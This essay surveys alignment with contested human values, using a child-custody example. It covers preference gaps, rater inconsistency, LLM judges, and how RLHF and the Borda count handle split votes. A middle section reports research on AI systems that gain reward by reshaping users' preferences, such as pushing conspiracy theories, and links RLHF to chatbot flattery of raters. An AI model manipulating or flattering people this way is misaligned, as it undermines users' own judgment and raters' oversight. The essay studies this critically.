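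In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a general case against scalar rewards, which consist of a single number. They say there is a preferential gap between two options when a person neither prefers one nor likes both equally. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps. A scalar reward cannot represent them. Utility functions over whole sequences of events can express some things that step-by-step rewards miss, such as the value of keeping a promise, but they still put everything in a single order, so they cannot represent gaps either.

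Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a number leaves out the reasons for a preference. A reward of 7 doesn't record whether the rater was thinking of the bond or the stable home, so it is hard to predict what the rater would want in a new case.

Defenders of complete rankings reply that gaps in a ranking leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that has A⁺ may swap it for B, since it prefers neither, and then swap B for A, which is worse than A⁺. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would not accept A after giving up A⁺. This works, but the agent has to keep track of its past choices.

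According to the paper, reward learning is still suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Summarising a parent's letter is probably such a task, but advising on where a child should live is not.

### Vectors, ranges and a fourth label

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several replacements for the single number. A vector-valued reward keeps a separate number for each value. An interval-valued utility gives each option a range. A conditional preference network records preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring the nearer school if the child has friends there. Intervals can represent a small gain to one of two options. But if an option counts as better only when its whole interval is higher than the other's, intervals can't represent small gains to both options, and neither can margins.

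The paper also models human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately under each value. They then commensurate, which means they rank the options as far as the context allows and leave some pairs unranked. Finally, they decide. The model describes how people choose and is not a design for AI systems. The authors concede that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

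The usual rule for comparing vectors is Pareto dominance, under which one option beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This rule leaves too many pairs unranked. Home A, with 9 for closeness and 5 for stability, does not dominate a home with 9.1 and 1, although few judges would hesitate between them. Wang makes the same objection with a more extreme pair: preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Wang adds that Pareto methods can't tell a gap from an exact tie, and that weighted sums never find a gap. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices, but considers the problem potentially solvable.

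Pareto methods can still rule out options that are worse on every count. In a study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each. They could then discard every rule that another rule beat on all three measures, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Using a range of weights would rule out more options, though someone has to choose the range. For example, home A beats the home that scores 9.1 and 1 at every weight from 0.5 to 0.65. A range can also distinguish gaps from ties, because a small gain breaks a tie but may not settle a gap.

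Scalar rewards were still the norm in 2026. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that even newer variants of RLHF are designed to combine comparisons into a single reward, which it calls a strong assumption. When a rater declines to choose, developers commonly discard the comparison.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets raters say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula to learn several rewards at once. The probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the reward differences between the options, and the probability of "incomparable" rises as the rewards more strongly favour different options.

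In the hard case, homes A and B differ by +3 for closeness and −4 for stability. With plausible settings for its other parameters (0.5 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for indifference and 0 for incomparability), the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that the rater will call the homes incomparable. In the easy case, where home B is violent and scores only 3 and 1, it gives a 98 per cent chance that the rater will prefer home A.

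This has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, every formula that behaves sensibly in extreme cases makes the fitting problem non-convex, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best. They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. Training produces a set of behaviours, none of which dominates another, so an AI model that has to give the parents one answer still needs some other way to choose it.

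### A child whom the decision will change

A custody decision affects how the child, once grown, will judge which home was better. Suppose that growing up with parent A would teach the child to value closeness above all, and growing up with parent B would teach the child to value order and independence. At 25, the child would approve of whichever upbringing the judge had chosen, which is a difficulty for Chambers's proposal to consult the child's hindsight. The problem would remain even if the child had a complete ranking of the options at every age.

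AI systems that talk to people for months or years can change their users' preferences too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

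In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob as he is now gives each step without them a reward of 10 and each step with them −100. Seeing one turns Bob into a believer by the next step, and Bob the believer gives a step with conspiracy theories 100 and a step without them −100. Over three steps the totals are:

| Policy | Judged by Bob as he is now | Judged by Bob the believer | Each step judged by Bob at that step |
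|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The last column favours converting Bob because two happy steps as a believer outweigh one unhappy step at the start, even though counting how he feels at every moment may look like a fair compromise.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count. Each fails in at least one of their examples, either by encouraging influence that seems wrong or by allowing the system to do almost nothing.

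| Whose judgment counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by changing the person into someone easier to please, as with Bob. |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step. |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in early views. It may also pursue an early ambition that makes the person miserable, such as becoming a poet. |
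| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone develop better than they would have alone, and it still pushes the would-be poet. |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their development | Doing nothing is often the only option left. |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system serves clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. It is also less capable. |
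| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it. |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | The versions may disagree so much that only doing nothing qualifies. |

These toy examples have known reward functions, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to judging by what the person values at the end, because raters assess a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison depends on several simplifications, but it is plausible that RLHF creates an incentive to sway raters.

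Another example in the paper has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, so we can't distinguish good influence from bad by the mathematics alone. A judge has the same problem when deciding whether parent B would teach the child independence or make the child cold.

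Three of the eight rules compare the AI system's influence with what would happen if it did nothing. An AI system can sometimes do nothing, for instance by declining to recommend either parent. A custody judge has no such option to compare against, because the child has to live somewhere and any home will influence the child's values.

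## What disagreement among raters shows

Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the separating parents. Sixty choose the reply that recommends parent A, and forty choose the one that recommends parent B. This split could come from two camps with firm and opposite values, or from people who thought both replies were fine and had to click on one, so a developer who reads it as a modest lead for parent A may be wrong. The right response differs in each case, and the developer can't tell from the count alone which case it is.

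### Five reasons for a split vote

Raters who compare the same two replies can disagree for at least five reasons:

- **Carelessness.** A rater skims the second reply, or mixes up the buttons.
- **Different readings of the instructions.** The form asks which reply is "more helpful". One rater takes this to mean better for the child, and another takes it to mean easier for the parents to act on.
- **No opinion.** A rater has no view about where the child should live but has to answer to get to the next item.
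- **An opinion made up on the spot.** A rater who has just read about the bond chooses parent A, but would have chosen parent B if the stable home had come first.
- **A difference in values.** One rater cares more about closeness, and another cares more about stability.

Only the last makes the question contested in the sense used so far. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly distinguish noise, unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, from signal, disagreement that comes from the nature of the task. They sort tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. When people count the words in a document, a disagreement means somebody miscounted. When they classify images, guidelines can settle most cases, but some images are ambiguous. When they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and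 reasonable people will give different answers.

A developer can use the scale to decide how much disagreement to expect, but not to explain any particular vote. Kraus and Kroll warn that subjective tasks contain plain errors too. A single comparison can also mix several kinds of task. A rater who marks one reply as better has judged both its facts and its choice of home with one click.

### Four kinds of answer

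Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments showed that people form many of their preferences while answering. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate.

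From this research the paper derives four categories of rating, each with its own remedy.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
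| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one | Train on it, and use methods that allow for different values |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to sort ratings into these categories. A temporal test repeats an item later, and low agreement between the two ratings suggests a non-attitude. A framing test rewords the item without changing its meaning, and a large shift suggests a constructed preference. An order test swaps the positions of the two replies to identify raters who favour whichever comes first. A cross-item test checks whether a rater's position is coherent across several items about the same value.

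None of these tests can detect when raters interpret the instructions differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all, as will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and the two will keep disagreeing. To find these differences, the developer has to interview raters about how they understood the criteria, or check statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups. The developer might train a model to adapt to each rater if their values differ, but should rewrite the form if they are answering different questions.

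### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in individual people's ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies in conversation, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

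These figures overstate the problem. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had practically identical replies. In about half the pairs, then, the rater may have reasonably scored two different replies differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description the user wanted. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, over a hundred of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who scored the worse prompt higher, as the researchers thought they should.

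The stricter analyses are more informative. In PRISM the researchers kept only the 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then read each case and classified it:

- They classed 25 cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes. One person scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
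- They classed 14 (32 per cent) as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
- They classed 4 (9 per cent) as measurement artifacts. One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- They classed a single case as a genuine but unsettled preference. The person gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

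The percentages cover only contradictory ratings, because the researchers left out everyone who answered consistently. Their method also helped produce one of their main results, that every contradiction about a greeting was a non-attitude. They classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about its content, and they had decided that nobody could have one about greetings. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data. Still, no sensible theory of values explains why someone would rate the same greeting both 10 and 100.

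In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another version of the request. The change in wording also lowered the average across all raters from 79.6 to 64.7. The inconsistency came from an interaction between prompts and raters, so checking only the average would wrongly attribute it to the prompts alone, and checking only individual raters would wrongly attribute it to the raters alone. Technical wording led to far more inconsistency than plain wording, with about a quarter of raters strongly inconsistent on the reactor pair, against 5 per cent on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The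 exact rates may not carry over to other material, because there were only three pairs and a single researcher judged the versions in each to be equivalent.

Advice about a child's home has the features that made raters inconsistent. Several legitimate standards apply and conflict with each other, and wording can make either parent's situation sound better or worse, since the same household could be described as "settled" or "rigid".

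### What happens when unsteady raters leave

If some raters contradict themselves, a developer may want to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms with a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

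A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than prompts in general. The researchers take this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1. There was no separate cluster of bad raters, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

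The steadier half of the raters scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean rating. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less steady half would raise the mean by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the steadier half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less steady half. The 18.6 per cent may combine these two counts, in which case keeping only the steadier half would flip about 11 per cent of verdicts. Either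 figure is large enough to matter for a safety filter. The new verdicts may not be better, though, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

The ratio may be a poor measure of consistency, because it penalises raters who draw distinctions within a theme. In the privacy theme, for example, a careful rater might give 5 to a harmless question about how schools record grades and 95 to a request for a particular child's address. If every theme ranged as widely as the whole dataset, this rater's ratio would be close to 1, the same as that of someone who scored at random. A rater who condemned everything to do with privacy would get a ratio near 0 and appear perfectly consistent. This might also explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, since raters who give low scores to the milder prompts in a theme will vary more within it and have a lower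 average.

A filter based on repeated items avoids this problem, because the two items are identical and the rater has no distinction to draw between them. But it can also remove honest ambivalence. The person who gave the political reply 63 and then 85 probably had a real view that was still forming. The researchers recognised this by reading the exchange, which an automatic filter would not do. A rater who thinks two replies are equally acceptable may also choose differently each time without changing their mind.

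### When a rater accepts both answers

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study raters like this one. An item has what they call "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could find more than one rating reasonable. Rating indeterminacy alone doesn't make the question itself indeterminate. A rater's response set is all the options the rater considers reasonable for an item. In the parents' case, it could be only parent A, only parent B, or both. A forced choice records only one option from the set.

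The framework separates two ways a recorded answer can misrepresent what the rater thinks. An error occurs when a rater who accepts only parent A marks parent B by mistake. Forced selection occurs when a rater who accepts both parents marks parent B because the form requires a single answer. More attention would prevent the error but not the forced selection.

Leave errors aside, and suppose that 25 per cent of raters accept only parent A, 5 per cent accept only parent B, and 70 per cent accept both. Let f be the share of those who accept both but pick parent A when they have to choose. The form will record:

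share for A = 0.25 + 0.70f

share for B = 0.05 + 0.70(1 − f)

If this group splits evenly, f is 0.5 and the result is 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The result would be the same if 60 per cent of the population accepted only parent A and 40 per cent accepted only parent B. Every rater in that divided population rejects one of the replies, while in the tolerant population 95 per cent accept parent A and 75 per cent accept parent B.

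Collecting more forced choices would not help, because many different populations could produce the same count. If raters who accept both replies always split evenly, a count of 60 to 40 is possible with anywhere from zero to 80 per cent of raters accepting both. The developer also doesn't know how those raters actually split. If they all pick the reply on the left, the tolerant population will vote 95 to 5 for parent A when the reply favouring A is on the left, and 75 to 25 for parent B when it is on the right, even though nobody's view of the child's interests has changed.

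This also shows how a consistency filter could go wrong. Raters who accept both homes and pick at random will contradict themselves about half the time when they see the item again. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement at that level as a likely sign of non-attitudes. If a developer removed these raters, the remaining vote would be 25 to 5, or 83 per cent for parent A. A population that mostly accepts either home would then seem to have a strong preference. The developer could avoid this by asking for response sets on both occasions, since these raters would answer "both" each time.

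### Choosing a model to judge in people's place

Developers who replace human raters with a language model usually check first whether it agrees with people. They collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into one "gold" label, often by majority vote, and count how often the model gives the same label. Guerdan and colleagues show that this check can be misleading when raters must pick a single label, because people and models may choose differently when more than one label is reasonable.

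Suppose a developer is choosing between two judge models for the tolerant population. The developer runs each model many times on the parents' case because its answers can vary between runs.

| | Picks A when forced | Accepts A | Accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% | 95% | 75% |
| Judge model 1 | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Judge model 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Judge model 1 accepts each reply exactly as often as people do, but picks parent A whenever it accepts both. Judge model 2 never accepts both. Model 2 would score better on a check based on the forced choices, where it matches people perfectly at 60 per cent, but model 1 would score better on a check based on response sets. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding up the squared differences between the model's acceptance rates and people's, which gives model 1 an error of 0 and model 2 an error of 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245.

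If the developer wants to block advice that most people would find unacceptable, model 1 will rightly let both replies through. Model 2 will block the reply that recommends parent B, although three-quarters of people accept it.

Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models to test how well such checks pick a judge for later jobs, such as filtering content or estimating how common a property is. In the worst case, the judge models selected by the standard forced-choice checks performed 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to reconstruct people's response sets under a range of assumptions about how often someone who picks one option would also accept another. The standard check can fail badly, but how often it does so in practice depends on how people fill in these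 forms.

Collecting response sets for every item would be expensive, but a developer who already has a large set of forced choices can ask both questions about a small sample of items. In the tolerant population, the developer would find that 35 of every 60 people who picked parent A also accepted parent B, and that 35 of every 40 who picked parent B also accepted parent A. If the sampled items are typical, the developer could use these rates to estimate response sets for the other items.

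The judge model's scores also need to be consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models scored the same text differently across runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. Repeating the request reveals this inconsistency but doesn't explain it. A model that alternates between two replies may be wrong half the time, or may be picking from a response set that contains both. Asking it which replies are acceptable is an easy way to find out more, though that answer may vary too.

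### Second looks and discussion

Letting raters examine a disagreement is another way to find out what causes it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them, such as whether utilitarianism is true. The raters, a few experts who were mostly the researchers themselves, judged 951 critiques of short argumentative texts rather than answering the questions directly. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including its strength, its clarity, the correctness of its claims, and how central its target was to the original argument. The idea is that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree about whether an objection to it is good.

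Raters scored each critique without seeing anyone else's scores. When their scores differed widely, they discussed why, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a revised score with an explanation. The original score stayed in the dataset, so later users can see how much raters disagreed at first and how much disagreement remained after discussion.

In one test, four raters scored all 52 critiques and two more scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Averaged across dimensions, individual raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, including one about a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected.

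Discussion may explain less of the change than these figures suggest. Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and this alone brought them closer to the final average, from 0.123 away to 0.077. She could also consult language models' scores, but found that they added little to the recheck. Rechecking takes much less time than a meeting, and it is safer because people in a meeting may defer to a confident colleague even when told not to.

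The causes of the disagreements are at least as useful as the scores. Raters most often differed because they had interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Some disagreements about correctness arose because raters had estimated the share of true claims by eye. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about how compelling an intuitive example was, and the third was about whether the original argument had already taken the objection into account. Only the one about the example looks much like a difference in values. But the raters were a small group who had worked on similar questions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced a different pattern.

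The same method would suit the replies to the parents. Raters who prefer different homes could still agree that one reply ignores the child's school, or that its argument about the bond is sound. They would score the reasoning in each reply and leave the choice between the homes open.

### Judges, caseworkers and the cases that reach them

Custody rulings provide weaker evidence about disagreement than ratings do, because one judge normally tries each case and an appeal court reviews that decision instead of collecting several independent ones. To measure agreement, researchers have to give the same file to several judges, evaluators or caseworkers and keep them from conferring.

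They also have to allow for agreement by chance, which can be high when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two caseworkers read the same 100 child protection files, and each recommends removing the child from home in 10 of them. They agree on removal in 4 files and on leaving the child at home in 84, so they agree in 88 per cent of the files. (These numbers are invented.) If each had picked 10 files at random, they would still have agreed in about 82 per cent. Kraus and Kroll advise against using raw percentages for this reason, and recommend scores such as Cohen's kappa:

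κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low score reflects a disagreement that matters to the families. At least one caseworker recommended removal in 16 files, but both recommended it in only 4 of them.

The choice of files matters just as much. Sandroni and Katz describe a selection effect that would make custody rulings look random even in a sound system, although critics sometimes cite the rulings' unpredictability against the best-interests standard. Parents who can foresee what a judge will decide have little reason to pay for a trial, so they settle, and the judge is left with cases in which the two sides are closely balanced.

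Suppose 1,000 couples separate. In 900 cases one parent is clearly the better choice, and the parents settle because any judge would say so. The other 100 cases all go to trial, and they are so balanced that a judge is equally likely to choose either parent. Two judges working independently would agree in about 50 of those 100 cases, but in about 950 of the full 1,000. Someone who studies the rulings will find that they look random, because the nine families in ten to whom the standard gives clear guidance never went to trial.

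Some parents take clear cases to trial because they are angry, because they overestimate their chances, or because one parent is violent and won't negotiate. Others settle balanced cases because they can't afford a lawyer. The selection effect also depends on parents being able to predict what judges will do. If the standard were unpredictable in most cases, parents would have no clear outcome to settle on, and more ordinary cases would reach trial.

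Researchers could test this by giving judges files from both settled and tried cases. If the judges agreed about the settled cases and split over the tried ones, selection would be a good explanation for the random-looking rulings. If they split over both, the standard itself would be the more likely cause. Neither result would refute Mnookin, who accepted that some cases are easy and didn't base his argument on counting rulings. A strong selection effect would mean that indeterminacy is less common among separating families as a whole than among those who go to trial, but the families at trial would still face it.

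Selection also affects rating data, and it can raise or lower the measured disagreement. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which their best judge models disagreed, so their dataset is harder than a random sample of arguments. Other developers discard items with high disagreement as low quality, which makes raters look more unanimous than they are. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports how they chose the items.

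### What to ask, and which answers to allow

When raters disagree, a form that records only one click doesn't let them explain why. For the parents' case, a better form would ask several short questions and let raters answer that they are unsure.

| Question | Answers allowed | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Does either reply get a fact wrong or leave out something important? | Yes or no for each reply, with the passage marked | Missed errors from differences in values |
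| Which replies would be acceptable advice about what is best for this child? | Only the first, only the second, both, neither, I can't judge | Firm views from tolerance, and both from having no opinion |
| If both are acceptable, is one better? | The first, the second, equally good, I can't rank them | A preference from a tie or a gap |
| What mattered most to your answer? | A few words | Different values from different readings of the question |

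The question says "best for this child" because "Which reply is more helpful?" would leave raters to decide whether they are serving the child, the parents or their own taste. A single "tie" button would also be ambiguous, because raters could use it for two good replies, two bad ones, or a case they hadn't understood.

More precise instructions are not always better, though. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers classifying violence on television who worked so hard to get raters to agree that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with that rating. A developer could likewise get near-perfect agreement about the parents by telling raters that the home with more hours of past care is always better. Kraus and Kroll suggest leaving such broad concepts to people's ordinary understanding and being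 precise about the task instead. They recommend training, practice rounds and short sessions, and a small pilot in which the developer looks into every disagreement. If clearer wording would resolve a disagreement, the developer should change the wording. If people still disagree because they see the child's interests differently, the instructions are clear enough.

Survey researchers find that answers change substantially when people are allowed to say they don't know, which suggests that many of the forced answers meant little. But a rater paid by the item could use an "I can't judge" option to skip difficult cases. The developer can watch for this by including a few items with obvious answers, and by asking raters who opt out whether they lacked information, didn't understand the question or had no view.

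Repeating items is another cheap safeguard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the earlier answer. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Each rater needs about 15 to 20 repeats to give a useful measure of consistency. Swapping the order of the replies in some repeats would also show whether position affects the choice, but a changed answer could then come from either the new order or the rater's inconsistency, so the developer should repeat other items unchanged.

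The developer should keep each rater's first answer, any later revision and the reason for it, rather than merging the answers into a majority label straight away. If the tolerant population filled in this form, the record would show 70 raters who accept either home, 25 who accept only parent A and 5 who accept only parent B. The developer could then ask the 30 raters who rejected one of the homes why they did so.

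## What a reward model learns from divided judgments

A standard reward model is trained only on which reply each rater chose, so its training data doesn't show that 70 of the 100 raters would accept either home.

### From a split vote to a reward gap

If d is the reward for reply A minus the reward for reply B, the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The developer fits the rewards by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For one comparison, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose. If the model gave that reply 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gave it only 10 per cent, the loss is 2.3. When 60 per cent of raters pick reply A, the average loss is:

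L = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

This is lowest when P = 0.6, which means that:

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The reward gap is 0.405 whether the raters are split into two opposed camps, find both replies acceptable but have to pick one, or misread the form. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. A small gap may therefore mean that everyone finds the replies about equally good, or that some people love each reply while others hate it.

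Many developers discard even the size of the split by turning the votes on each item into a single majority label. Reply A then wins every time in the data, and the loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so only the other training settings limit it. A developer can avoid this by training on the 60 per cent share itself, known as a soft label.

### What training does with a small gap

The next step is to train the policy. Developers usually maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drift, which is β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the policy that does this best. It gives each reply a probability proportional to:

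starting probability × e^(reward / β)

With two replies, the odds of reply A after training are the starting odds times e^(d/β), where e^(d/β) is 1.5^(1/β) in this example. If the starting model picks each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, so the trained policy recommends parent A about 98 per cent of the time. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, matching the raters' 60 to 40 split. The table also includes two starting models that lean towards parent B.

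| Starting model recommends A | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

With no penalty, the policy would always recommend parent A, even if the raters had split 51 to 49. The reward here matches the raters' votes exactly, so this is a separate problem from over-optimisation of a flawed reward.

The policy matches the votes only when β is 1 and the starting model gives the replies equal probability. Xiao and colleagues found that starting models rarely do. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the starting probabilities for pairs of replies were often close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is partly due to length, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each extra word makes the reply less likely. A minority view can therefore disappear because the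 replies that express it are long.

The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that each reply's probability is proportional to e^reward and the policy reproduces the 60 to 40 split. The plain version produced gibberish because it also gave some probability to an enormous number of meaningless strings. A modified version applies the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on a smaller model.

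This match is not obviously a good goal for a developer. A policy that recommends parent A to 60 per cent of families and parent B to the rest would give opposite advice to families with identical facts. Mnookin worried about the same unfairness in judges' decisions. Also, the split in the tolerant population mostly reflects forced choices.

### The Borda count

With three possible replies, the reward model can also rank them in an order that a majority rejects. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which criterion the rater used. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on ratings with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability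 of beating the others.

The proof assumes that:

- the developer has unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally likely to come up;
- the loss includes a small term that keeps the rewards from growing too large;
- the reward model can give any option any score.

At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, apart from a small correction for the extra term in the loss. An option with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

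Suppose a third reply recommends shared care, with the child spending half the time in each home. Of 100 raters, 55 rank A first, shared care second and B third, and the other 45 rank shared care first, B second and A third.

| Reply | Beats A | Beats shared care | Beats B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Shared care | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| B | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

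Shared care has the highest average, although a majority of raters prefer A to shared care. If we set the reward for A at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for shared care and −0.99 for B. The model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of raters prefer shared care to A, but only 45 per cent do. If the starting model is equally likely to recommend each option and β is 0.1, the trained policy recommends shared care more than 99 per cent of the time.

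This could be a sensible result. Nobody ranks shared care last, whereas 45 raters rank A last, and a family may do better with an arrangement that everyone can accept. But the developer hasn't decided to favour compromise, and the ranking depends on which other replies are in the data. If the raters had never seen reply B, A would have beaten shared care by 55 to 45. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the known faults of the Borda count and notes that adding similar options can change the winner.

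Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 55 supporters of A insincerely ranked shared care last, the averages would be 55 per cent for A, 50 for B and 45 for shared care, and A would win.

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't contain enough information about how large each benefit is.

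*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can miss the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. In the example, the Condorcet winner is A. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a policy whose outputs no other policy can beat on average. It would recommend A every time, so the 45 raters who rank A last would still have no influence on the advice.

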